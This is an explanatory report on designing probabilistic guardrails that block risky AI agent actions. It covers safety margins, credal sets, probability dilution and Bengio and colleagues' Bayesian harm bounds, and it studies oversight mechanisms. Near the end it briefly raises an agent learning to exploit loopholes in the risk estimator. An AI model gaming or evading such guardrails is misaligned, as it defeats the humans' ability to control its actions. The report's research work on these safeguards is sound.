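The best-known AI rule on safety margins doesn't specify how large they should be. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its part on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin when they apply them. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for uncertainty about whether the model will become more capable after the assessment, whether the tests brought out everything it can do, and whether people will get around the safeguards. Companies must also describe their margins in the report they submit to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

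The Code gives no number, unit or method of calculation for the safety margin. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the duty as having to "quantify the safety margin", which is stronger than what the Code requires. A company could probably comply with a written explanation, since the Code accepts qualitative estimates of risk, such as a score of "critical", and a numerical margin can't be subtracted from those.

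The Code's margin is also a different kind of margin from a guardrail's. It applies to a decision about a whole model, and companies must define their risk levels in terms of the model's capabilities, though they may add risk estimates. A company might, for example, act as though a model had reached a dangerous level when its test score was still 10 points short. To turn that margin into a limit on the probability of harm, the company would have to know how the score relates to harm. Under the Code, a margin should reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which comes close to a guard band. A company that recorded how often and by how much its earlier tests had understated a model's abilities could calculate a margin from that record.

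A company cannot say how far a threshold lies below its limit unless the limit is measurable, and AI companies' policies define their limits poorly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only published frameworks, so some companies may keep margins that their documents do not mention.

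Companies may have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical margin would make violations much easier to prove. A regulator could remove that disincentive by setting one margin for everyone, as the anti-doping agency does for its laboratories, but it would first have to set a common limit that every company could measure.

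## Replacing one probability with a set of probabilities

A fixed margin makes the same allowance for every action, whether the predictor has data on thousands of similar actions or on three. To make the allowance depend on the evidence, the predictor can report a range of harm probabilities, such as 0.6% to 1.8%, instead of one number. Philosophers and statisticians have studied such ranges for decades under the name "imprecise probability". They disagree about how to act on a range, and some think a perfectly rational person would never need one.

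### Credal sets and their bounds

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone treats as compatible with the evidence. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. If harm has a lower probability of 0.6% and an upper probability of 1.8%, the absence of harm has a lower probability of 98.2% and an upper probability of 99.4%.

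The philosopher Isaac Levi was an early advocate of such sets, in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) distinguishes two reasons for using them. Some people have a definite probability but can state it only roughly, while others have made no definite judgement. A guardrail may need a set for either reason. The gap between the prediction and the posterior is like the first case, and more computation narrows it. If the data are insufficient to favour one prior over another, the posterior itself is unsettled and only more data will help.

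The statistician Peter Walley worked out much of the mathematics in a 1991 book. He read a lower bound as the highest price a person would pay for a gamble, as Troffaes (2018) explains in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. With the interval above, a person would pay up to 0.60 for a ticket worth 100 if the action causes harm, would sell one for no less than 1.80, and wouldn't trade at prices in between. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1983), in *Decision making with unreliable probabilities*, added a measure of how reliable each distribution is. In their theory, a decision maker first drops the distributions that are not reliable enough, then judges each action by its worst case among the rest.

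One simple way to get a set is to start from many priors. Suppose that 1 of 165 similar actions in the past caused harm, and take every prior that carries as much weight as two further observations. The most optimistic prior counts both of these as harmless and gives a harm probability of 1/167, or 0.6%. The most pessimistic counts both as harmful and gives 3/167, or 1.8%. (The members of a set can also be posteriors under rival theories of how the harm comes about.)

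### Deciding with an interval

In the running example, a release is worth 1 − 100p, where p is the probability of harm, so it is worth 0.4 if p is 0.6% and −0.8 if p is 1.8%. Withholding is worth 0 for every probability in the set. Troffaes compares the main rules for choosing in such cases.

| Rule | How it works | Result for 0.6% to 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Choose the option with the best worst-case expected value | Withhold, since −0.8 is below 0 |
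| Interval dominance | Reject an option only if its best expected value is below another option's worst | Both stay open, since 0 lies between −0.8 and 0.4 |
| Maximality | Reject an option only if one alternative has a higher expected value under every member | Both stay open |
| E-admissibility | Keep an option if at least one member ranks it best | Both stay open: 0.7% favours release and 1.5% favours withholding |

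Maximality and E-admissibility always give the same result when there are only two options. Interval dominance also gives that result here because withholding has the same value under every probability in the set. All three rules require release if the whole interval is below 1%, require withholding if the whole interval is above 1%, and permit either option otherwise.

With more options, the rules can give different results, which matters for designs that include a fallback or a restricted version of an action. Troffaes gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%, with six bets on offer. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens, and Γ-maximin selects it because every other bet has a lower worst-case expected value. But no probability in the range makes it the best bet. A bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails has a higher expected value whenever the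 probability of heads is above 35%, and one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads has a higher expected value whenever it is below about 41%. Choosing the first of these with a probability of 80% and the second with 20% gives an expected 2.4 whatever the coin's probability of heads. E-admissibility rejects the 2.35 bet because it is never the best, while maximality and interval dominance do not reject it.

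Interval dominance is the most permissive of the four rules. In the coin example, it keeps a bet that is worse than another at every probability in the range. But it is faster to apply. With ten options, it requires calculating 20 bounds, whereas maximality requires 90, so Troffaes suggests using it first to eliminate the clearly worse options.

He says the choice of rule depends on what the decision maker wants. A guardrail has to act on every proposal, so a rule that leaves both options open needs a second rule for those cases. The guardrail could send those proposals to a person or fall back on the worst case, which with two options amounts to using Γ-maximin from the start. Γ-maximin is also the natural choice under a hard limit. If no released action may have a harm probability above 1%, and any probability in the set might be right, the upper probability must be at most 1%.

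### What a set adds to a fixed margin

For a choice between release and withholding, Γ-maximin reduces to comparing the upper probability with the cutoff. If every interval ran from 0.2 percentage points below the prediction to 0.2 above it, this would give the same 0.8% cutoff as before. A set is useful because its width can differ between actions.

Suppose a second kind of action has caused harm in 10 of 1,650 cases. Its harm rate is 0.61%, the same as the first kind's, so a guardrail with a fixed margin of 0.2 points would release both. With the same priors, however, the interval for the second kind runs only from 0.61% to 0.73%, so the worst-case rule releases it and withholds the first. The worst-case rule can also be less strict than a fixed margin. If 900 of 100,000 cases had caused harm, the upper probability would be 0.902% and the guardrail could release the action, although a cutoff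 of 0.8% would block it.

The guardrail blocks new kinds of action at first, because with no past cases the interval runs from 0% to 100%. The upper probability falls to 1% only after 198 harmless outcomes and no harmful ones. Someone has to allow those first 198 actions, or run them in a test environment, before the guardrail releases any.

The interval measures how much the priors disagree, but it leaves out sampling error, the luck in which outcomes happened to occur. For 10 harmful outcomes in 1,650, the standard error of the harm rate is 0.19 percentage points, more than the full width of the interval, so the true rate could easily be above 0.73%. This matters little for a break-even decision, because each probability in the set is already an average over the possible rates. To show that the rate itself is below a hard limit, a designer would need a wider interval that allows for sampling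 error.

Using a set of probabilities doesn't remove the jump in the decision at the threshold either. With 14 harmful outcomes in 1,650, the upper probability is 0.97%, and with 15 it is 1.03%, so one more harmful outcome reverses the decision for every later action of that kind. If a model estimates the upper probability directly, an error in the last digit can also reverse the decision. The permissive rules have two jumps, one where the upper probability crosses 1% and one where the lower probability does. An error in the estimated bound can still cause a breach, so the designer may need a safety margin as well as the set.

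### When worse data make a danger look smaller

Satellite operators have a more serious reason to distrust a single probability. When tracking data indicate that two objects will pass close to each other, the operator computes the probability of a collision and moves the satellite if that probability is too high. Beyond a certain point, poorer tracking data lower the computed probability. Engineers call this effect probability dilution, and *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines it.

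Suppose the two objects collide if their centres come within 5 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they will pass 25 metres apart. A simplified version of the standard calculation, with equal uncertainty in both directions, gives the following results.

| Standard deviation of the position estimate | Computed collision probability | Warning at a 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.21% | No |
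| 17.5 m | 1.47% | Yes |
| 100 m | 0.12% | No |
| 800 m | 0.002% | No |

At first, more uncertainty raises the calculated probability of a collision, because the 25-metre gap could be an error. As uncertainty grows further, the probability spreads over a larger area, and less of it falls within the small disc where a collision happens. Once the standard deviation passes about 35 metres, the calculated probability stays below 1% even if the best estimate is a direct hit.

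Uncertainties of hundreds of metres are normal in this work. Operators use much lower cutoffs than 1%, but even these miss collisions when the uncertainty is large enough. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this cutoff would catch about 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the objects' combined radius, about 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

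A guardrail could make the same mistake wherever harm requires an unknown quantity to fall within a narrow range. Suppose a maintenance job corrupts data only if it starts in the same minute as a backup. If the predictor has enough information to place the backup within a ten-minute window, it puts the probability of harm at 10% and the guardrail blocks the job. If it has only the information that the backup happens sometime that day, the probability is 1 in 1,440, or about 0.07%, and the guardrail lets the job run.

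Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that probabilities must add up to one. When the data are poor, little belief in a collision is reasonable, but all the remaining belief then goes to "no collision", which the data do not support either. Their false confidence theorem extends this to any method that turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For any level of belief, however high, there is some false claim about the quantity to which the method will almost always assign at least that much belief.

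The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution assigns it almost no probability. The claim that the value lies outside this region is false, yet it gets nearly all of the probability. For example, if the true harm rate is exactly 1% and the posterior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the posterior assigns at least 99.9% probability to the false claim that the rate is outside the range 0.9999% to 1.0001%.

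Nobody would want to know whether a harm rate lies outside some small region, so the false confidence theorem alone is no reason to give up posteriors. Balch and colleagues accept that one must check case by case whether the affected claims matter in practice. For satellites they do, because "the objects will miss each other" is a claim that a value lies outside a small region. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) also treats dilution as a special case of false confidence.

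One remedy is to replace the average over unknown positions with a region around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with, say, 99.9% confidence. The operator moves the satellite if the two regions come within the objects' combined radius of each other. Poor data make the regions larger and a manoeuvre more likely. With regions of four standard deviations, the rate of collisions over many encounters is at most 0.227%, provided that the tracking errors are unbiased and normally distributed. The operator will have to move the satellite far more often unless it first pays for better tracking.

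In the backup example, the corresponding step is to treat every start time that the data have not ruled out as possible. The upper probability of harm is then 100%, and the guardrail blocks the job until more data are available. This works only if the interval is wide enough. Replacing 0.07% with a range from 0.05% to 0.09% would not change the guardrail's decision. Balch and colleagues point out that a method can break the adding-up rule very slightly and still have almost the same problem.

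A Bayesian can reply that the low probability may be correct. Suppose 10,000 encounters each have a computed collision probability of 0.1%, and the prior matches how often objects really pass at each distance. About ten encounters will end in a collision. If an uneventful pass without a manoeuvre is worth 1 and a collision is worth -99, then doing nothing gains about 9,000 in total, while moving the satellite every time gains nothing. An operator who does nothing fails to prevent all ten collisions but still makes the better decision. In a footnote, Balch and colleagues allow that a posterior based on such a prior is arguably a real frequency. The standard collision calculation, however, is equivalent to using a flat prior, which treats every position of one object relative to the other as equally likely before any tracking.

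The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Bayesian calculation gives the chance of a collision given the data, which a break-even decision requires. Balch and colleagues start from a collision that is about to happen and ask how likely the operator is to miss it. Someone who has promised to detect nine out of ten impending collisions cannot do so with a cutoff that never triggers, even if the probabilities are well calibrated. For rare harms, the Bayesian answer also depends heavily on a prior that few developers could check.

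### When learning widens the interval

Sets have their own puzzle, called dilation, in which learning something makes an interval wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents a version by the philosopher Roger White. Somebody writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They then paint over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. Before the toss, your probability of heads is one half. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Since you have no idea whether it is, your probability of heads now runs from 0 to 1. The interval would have widened in the same way if the negation had landed face up.

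A worst-case guardrail can run into this with an ordinary test. Suppose an action has a harm probability of 0.9%, so the guardrail would release it. A scanner shows one colour for 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, but nobody recorded whether that colour is red or green. If the scanner shows red, the harm probability is 7.6% if red is the warning colour and 0.1% if green is. The interval is therefore 0.1% to 7.6%, and a green result would give the same interval. The guardrail withholds the action after either result, so a free scan has made it lose a release worth 0.1 on average.

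This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem for single probabilities that, roughly, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* discusses the charge that dilation violates this principle.

Defenders answer that the new information only seems irrelevant. In the coin example, it is irrelevant only if the claim has a probability of exactly one half, and you had no grounds for that number. They add that an interval is a poor summary of a set. The intervals after red and after green are identical, but the members that give harm a high probability after red give it a low one after green. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* argues that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so giving up sets of probabilities would not avoid them.

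These replies may settle whether dilation is rational, but the guardrail still blocked a useful action. The designer can avoid this by choosing a policy before the scan. At that stage, "release whatever the colour" has an expected value of 0.1 under every member of the set, while "release only on green" has an expected value as low as −0.70, so the worst-case rule favours ignoring the scanner. A better solution is to test the scanner on one or two actions known to be harmful to learn which colour is the warning.

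### Passing up a sure gain

The best-known argument against sets of probabilities concerns sequences of decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines you are offered two bets on whether it will rain, one right after the other. On bet A, you lose 10 dollars if it rains and win 15 if it doesn't. On bet B, you win 15 dollars if it rains and lose 10 if it doesn't. If you take both, you gain 5 dollars whether or not it rains.

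Suppose your probability of rain is the interval from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected value between −5 and 12.5, and bet B between −7.5 and 10. Under Γ-maximin, applied to each bet separately, you reject both, and the permissive rules allow you to do the same. Elga finds it absurd that a rational person could do this, since you know from the start that you will be offered both. You could avoid it by betting as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then you might as well have a single probability.

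Elga also considers rules that tie the second decision to the first. You might plan to accept B whenever you refuse A, or count the pair of refusals as irrational even though each refusal is permissible. He objects that once you have refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences as if A had never existed, so the earlier refusal should make no difference if all you care about is money.

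Levi had already accepted the conclusion that Elga calls absurd, and saw no duty to use the same distribution for both choices. Chandler replied that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga had given no reason to insist on the stronger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of decision rule for sets of probabilities does forbid refusing both bets. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that this kind of rule has odd consequences in other cases, and defended rules that merely permit refusing both. The encyclopedia adds that even if no good decision rule existed, a set of probabilities could still correctly describe what somebody believes.

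A simple example shows the same loss for a guardrail. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, exactly one of which is harmful, and nothing indicates which. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly gives each action a 0.5% probability of harm, so the guardrail releases them all. The 199 harmless actions gain 199 and the harmful one loses 99, for a certain total of 100. A credal set that includes every possibility gives each action an upper probability of harm of 100%, so a worst-case guardrail that assesses the actions one at a time blocks all 200 and gains nothing.

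If the agent assessed the whole batch as a single decision, the same worst-case rule would release everything. Elga's objection to looking at sequences has little force here, because a designer chooses the policy once and cares about its total result. In practice, though, it is difficult to know the batch in advance. If the agent stopped after ten releases and one of them was the harmful action, the total would be −90. A hard limit on each action requires blocking all 200 when any of them might be the harmful one.

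### Are the edges arbitrary?

If the evidence cannot justify a harm probability of exactly 1.2%, it is hard to see how it could justify bounds of exactly 0.6% and 1.8%. Putting a set of possible values around each bound doesn't solve this, because those sets would have exact bounds too. Averaging over the members doesn't help either, because the average is a single probability again. With equal weight on every value between 0.6% and 1.8%, the average is 1.2%, and the guardrail would withhold the action on that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia's pragmatic answer is to use the simplest model that is adequate for the task, and to go beyond a single probability only where using one causes problems.

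Including every possible prior doesn't solve the problem either, because the set then contains priors that put the chance of harm at 0% and at 100%. No data can change those priors, so the interval stays at 0% to 100%. Walley replied that such a set models complete ignorance and that nobody should expect it to be useful. He added that sets close to it can give reasonable results, but the designer still has to decide how close the set should be.

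In the running example, that decision is the weight of the priors, which was two observations. Under the worst-case rule, the guardrail withholds the action with 1 harmful outcome in 165 if the weight is above about 0.66 observations, and releases it if the weight is lower. It releases the action with 10 harmful outcomes in 1,650 for any weight up to about 6.6. The choice of weight therefore matters a great deal when there are few data, but soon stops mattering as data accumulate. A designer who used a single probability could also learn this by trying several priors, but would then in effect be using a set of probabilities.

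### Credal predictors in machine learning

Training a model to output sets of probabilities is harder than training it to output single probabilities. Developers normally train a predictor with a score that is best, on average, when the predictor reports the true probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites proofs that no score expressed as a single number can strictly favour the correct set in the same way. Machine learning researchers therefore mostly build the set indirectly. The naive credal classifier, which Marco Zaffalon and colleagues applied to diagnosing dementia, starts from a set of priors and can return several diagnoses when the data are insufficient to single one out. Developers can also train several neural networks on the same task and use their lowest and highest probabilities as the bounds.

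Such an interval may contain the true probability less often than it should. Suppose a developer trains five networks whose errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The highest of their harm probabilities is below the truth only if all five are too low, which happens about 3% of the time. But networks trained on the same data also share errors caused by gaps in those data. Suppose the individual errors are normally distributed and a shared error lowers all five estimates by one standard deviation of those individual errors. The upper bound is then too low about 42% of the time. If the shared error were twice as large, even twenty networks would all be too low about 63% of the time. Because the networks would agree closely, the interval would be narrow and would look like good evidence.

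Conformal methods can supply a guarantee here, as they did for the rate of harmful releases. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Alireza Javanmardi, David Stutz and Eyke Hüllermeier, 2024) proposes a method that needs cases labelled with a whole probability distribution instead of a single outcome. The paper applies it to a language task in which many people judge the same pair of sentences, so the spread of their answers can stand in for the true distribution. A guardrail developer has no such labels, because an agent installs a particular patch on a particular server only once, and the patch either causes an outage or doesn't.

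The developer can check groups of actions. Of all the released actions with an upper probability close to 1%, no more than about 1% should turn out harmful. As with single predictions, this check takes thousands of outcomes and can miss an error about one kind of action within the group. A predictor that always gives the interval "0% to 100%" is never wrong, but its intervals are useless, so a developer who reports how often the intervals were right should also report how wide they were and how many harmless actions the guardrail blocked because of them.

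## Taking the worst case over plausible hypotheses

A designer who works with a set of probabilities has to decide which ones belong in it. A Bayesian predictor gives a weight to every hypothesis it considers, so the designer can keep those with enough weight and judge each action by the most pessimistic of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proved that under certain conditions the worst-case probability of harm is unlikely ever to be lower than the true one. The conditions are hard to meet, and the rule for choosing the hypotheses adds a new point at which a tiny change can reverse the decision.

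### From theories to a harm bound

The paper calls its hypotheses theories. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations and a probability of harm to any proposed action. Each theory also has a prior weight, which the predictor updates as observations arrive. The paper assumes that one of these theories, the true theory, generates the observations, but nobody knows which one.

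The ordinary posterior probability of harm is a weighted average over all theories. The paper uses a committee to explain why this average may not be safe enough. Suppose every member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. If that member expects harm and most of the others don't, the majority will outvote the member who is right. But the highest estimate on the committee can never be lower than the right member's.

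Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even unlimited observations can be consistent with several causal models if they do not cover every possible intervention. If administrators have only restarted a server at night, when traffic is low, their records cannot show whether restarts are always harmless or harmless only in low traffic. An agent that proposes a restart at noon needs to take both possibilities into account.

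Taking the worst case over every conceivable theory would block every action, so the paper considers only plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the log-odds trigger α in the Scientist AI guardrail.) This fraction never rises down the ranking, so the plausible set is always the top part of the list. The set always contains the leading theory, whose fraction is 100%, and it is finite for any α above zero. The harm bound is the highest harm probability under any theory in the set, and the guardrail withholds the action if this bound is above the cutoff.

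### What the propositions guarantee

The paper proves three bounds on the harm probability under the true theory. In the table, w is the prior weight of the true theory and ε is the permitted failure probability. (The paper writes δ for ε, but this report already uses δ for the predictor's error bound.) All three require w > 0 and a finite or countable list of theories.

| Proposition | Further conditions | Bound on the true harm probability | When it holds |
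|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and no two theories are identical | Harm probability of the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability | From some unknown number of observations onwards |
| 4.3 | None | That largest product, divided by εw | At all times, with probability at least 1 − ε |
| 4.5 | α is below εw | Highest harm probability in the plausible set | At all times, with probability at least 1 − ε |

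Proposition 3.3 depends on the true theory eventually having the largest weight. Once it does, any theory with a larger product of weight and harm probability than the true theory must also have a larger harm probability. The average can still underestimate the true harm probability, even very late. Suppose the true theory has 99% of the weight and a harm probability of 1.01%, while a rival with the other 1% has a harm probability of zero. The average is 0.9999%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action if it used the average, but would block it if it used the bound, which is 1.01%.

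The proposition doesn't specify how many observations are enough. According to the paper, each observation increases the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to a rival's by, on average, the relative entropy between the two theories. If the true theory gives an outage rate of 0.5% and the rival gives 1%, the ratio takes about 1,500 observations on average to grow tenfold. The independence condition is also unrealistic for an agent, because an agent's actions change what it observes next.

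Propositions 4.3 and 4.5 drop that condition. They rely on a limit to how far the data are likely to lower the weight that a Bayesian predictor gives the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of this weight does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could make a profit on average by buying the share and waiting for that rise. So the true theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below one twentieth of its prior value.

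Suppose there are four theories with equal prior weights, so w is 25%, and the designer accepts a failure probability of 5%. With probability at least 95%, the true theory's weight never drops below 1.25%. If α is below 1.25%, every theory with a weight of at least 1.25% is in the plausible set, because the combined weight in the comparison cannot exceed 100%. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

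Unlike the fixed margin, this guarantee bounds the risk under the true theory, and does so for every action at once. It therefore holds even if the posterior is wrong about the world. As long as the true theory stays in the set, the agent can search through any number of actions without finding one whose risk the bound understates. But if the true theory drops out, the bound may be too low for many actions at the same time.

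The paper also shows that the guaranteed minimum for the true theory's weight can hardly be raised in general. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. In the 5% of cases in which that observation occurs, the true theory loses most of its weight, and no later data can restore it. A prior weight of 10% would fall to about 0.55% and stay there, just above the guaranteed minimum of 0.5%.

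### Four theories and one proposed action

In an example that is not from the paper, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor considers four theories about what the patch will do.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Share compared with α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 0.5% | 22.2% |
| C | 7% | 4% | 7.2% |
| D | 3% | 30% | 3% |

Theory D might be that someone has tampered with the patch. The average harm probability is 1.35%, and D accounts for two thirds of it, so a guardrail that uses the average with a 1% cutoff withholds the patch. Under the plausible-set rule, the result depends on α. At α = 0.1, the set contains only A and B, the bound is 0.5%, and the guardrail releases the patch. At α = 0.05, the set also contains C and the bound is 4%. At α = 0.02, the set contains all four theories and the bound is 30%.

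The worst-case rule is less cautious than the average if α is large. At α = 0.1 it ignores C and D, while the average still gives them some influence. A large α also weakens the guarantee. With equal prior weights of 25%, Proposition 4.5 requires ε to be more than four times α, so the guaranteed probability is at most 60% at α = 0.1, 80% at α = 0.05 and 92% at α = 0.02. A designer who wants 99% must set α below 0.0025.

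At such a low α, the rule can be far too cautious. Suppose D's weight falls to 0.3% and A gains the difference. The average harm probability is now 0.54%, and releasing the patch is worth 0.46 on average in the running example. But at α = 0.002, D is still in the set, and the bound stays at 30% because the maximum doesn't depend on the weights of the theories in the set.

### A second knife edge

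With the original weights and α set to 0.07, theory C's share is 7.2%, so it is in the set and the bound is 4%. If C's weight falls from 7% to 6.7% and A's rises to 70.3%, C's share becomes 6.9% and C drops out. The bound then falls to 0.5% and the guardrail allows a patch it would have blocked, while the average only falls from 1.35% to 1.34%. A single observation about 5% less probable under C than under A would be enough to cause this shift.

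This is a second point, besides the cutoff, where a small change can flip the decision, and a flip here can do much more harm. At the edge of the plausible set, the bound can jump from far above the cutoff to well below it. If C is the true theory, releasing the patch loses 3 on average, fifteen times the largest loss that an ordinary prediction error could cause at the cutoff. If D is true, it loses 29, although D was already outside the set before the weights changed.

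Proposition 4.5 doesn't rule out either decision. With equal priors and α = 0.07, it guarantees only that the true theory stays in the set with about 72% probability, and the loss of C may be one of the failures it allows. A designer could lower α to allow for errors in the estimated weights, just as a safety margin lowers the cutoff. An error would then be less likely to remove the true theory, but the edge would only move to a lower weight.

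Proposition 4.3 avoids the second edge because its bound uses the largest product of weight and harm probability. This product changes continuously with both, so no theory's influence disappears suddenly. In the example, D has the largest product, 0.9%. With equal priors and ε = 30%, the bound is 0.9% divided by 0.075, or 12%, and the small shift from C to A leaves it unchanged. The guardrail still has a jump where the bound crosses the cutoff.

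The drawback is that the bound is very loose. It is 72% for a failure probability ε of 5%, and 360% for 1%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Even if theory A, whose harm probability is 0.1%, had all the weight, the bound at ε = 5% would be 8%, so the guardrail would still withhold the patch. The paper acknowledges that this bound can be much larger than 1 and favors the plausible set.

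The rule in Proposition 3.3 also has a jump, because its bound is the harm probability of whichever theory has the largest product. In the example, that theory is D, so the bound is 30%. If D's weight fell from 3% to 0.94% and B gained the difference, D's product would still be slightly larger than C's. At 0.93%, C's would be larger, and the bound would drop to 4%.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small simulated bandit problem with exact posteriors. A bandit is a set of options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. This one had ten arms, each described by ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward, which also varied randomly each time the agent chose an arm. The agent could see every arm's features but had to infer the hidden list from its rewards. Each of the 1,024 possible lists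 corresponded to a theory, and all had the same prior weight.

If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. The paper compares this to a company whose profits conflict with safety. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm.

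The paper compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at different cutoffs. The first used the plausible set of Proposition 4.5. The second used the rule in Proposition 3.3, although the proposition's assumptions did not hold. The third used the posterior average, and the fourth used the harm probability under the true theory. The paper calls the fourth the "cheating" guardrail because a real guardrail would have no access to the true theory.

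With the cheating guardrail, the agent died in almost no episodes at low cutoffs but in many at a cutoff of 10%. The guardrail made no mistakes about the risk, so those deaths came from the high cutoff. If an agent took 25 actions that each had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, it would die in about 93% of episodes. At 1% per action, it would still die in about 22%.

Under the averaging guardrail, the agent never died at low cutoffs but died often at higher ones, and it generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail. With α close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely rejected an arm. The agent died often, but the extra risk brought more reward. This trend began to reverse at a cutoff of 10% and a high α, because early deaths left less time to earn reward. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, and both deaths and rewards were low even at the higher cutoffs.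 The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was similarly conservative.

At intermediate values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. This is disappointing for the worst-case rule because the problem suited it well. The true theory was on the list, its prior weight was known, and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly.

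A separate run of 10,000 episodes, without guardrails or deaths, measured how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The bound was high enough more often than Proposition 4.5 guarantees, especially at larger values of α. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an underestimate. The overall rate was high because of the less dangerous arms, where an overestimate matters less. A developer who checks such a bound should report the results for dangerous actions separately.

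The experiment also shows how small α must be. Each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires α below about 0.0001. Above about 0.001, the proposition guarantees nothing. The intermediate settings that let the agent earn a reasonable reward may therefore have had no formal guarantee.

### What a working guardrail would still need

The paper lists overcaution as its first open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Nobody has a general bound on how many useful actions these theories would block. In the server example, records of night-time restarts would never rule out the theory that a restart at noon is dangerous. Someone would have to try restarting a server at noon, perhaps a test server.

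Computing the posterior is another problem. The paper suggests training a neural network to estimate it quickly (amortized inference). In a blog post about the paper, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio presented the results as a step towards practical guardrails. One of his co-authors was more guarded in a forum post with the paper's title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. He agreed that getting such an oracle is the hard part, and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" instead of a formal proof of safety.

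Even with good estimates of the posterior, the guardrail has to find the most pessimistic theory in the set each time the agent proposes an action. According to the paper, approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Simple sampling can miss theories that have little weight. A sample of 100 theories, drawn according to their weights, has about a 5% chance of missing theory D, which has 3% of the weight. Even 10,000 draws would miss a theory with 0.01% of the weight 37% of the time. A miss can lower the bound from 30% to 4% without any sign that something is wrong. The paper suggests a search designed to favour cautious theories, but it does not test one.

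Complete theories of the world may also be too large to handle. The hope in the paper is that partial explanations could replace them, much as a cautious person imagines a few ways a plan might go wrong. The developer must also turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that has a probability. The paper again proposes keeping several interpretations and weighting them.

A neural network would make errors in both the weights and the harm probabilities. An ordinary safety margin can cover errors in the harm probabilities, but covering errors in the weights also requires a lower α. The paper also raises the question of how to stop the agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The guarantee for all actions at once holds only for exact calculations, so the problem of search returns with a neural network.

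### Pessimism with a mentor

The paper suggests limiting overcaution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter (2020). *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* studies an idealized agent that chooses its own actions. The agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until together they cover more than a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models.

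An agent like this would avoid anything new, so at each step it can hand the decision to the mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case reward is zero, because then every plan might be disastrous.

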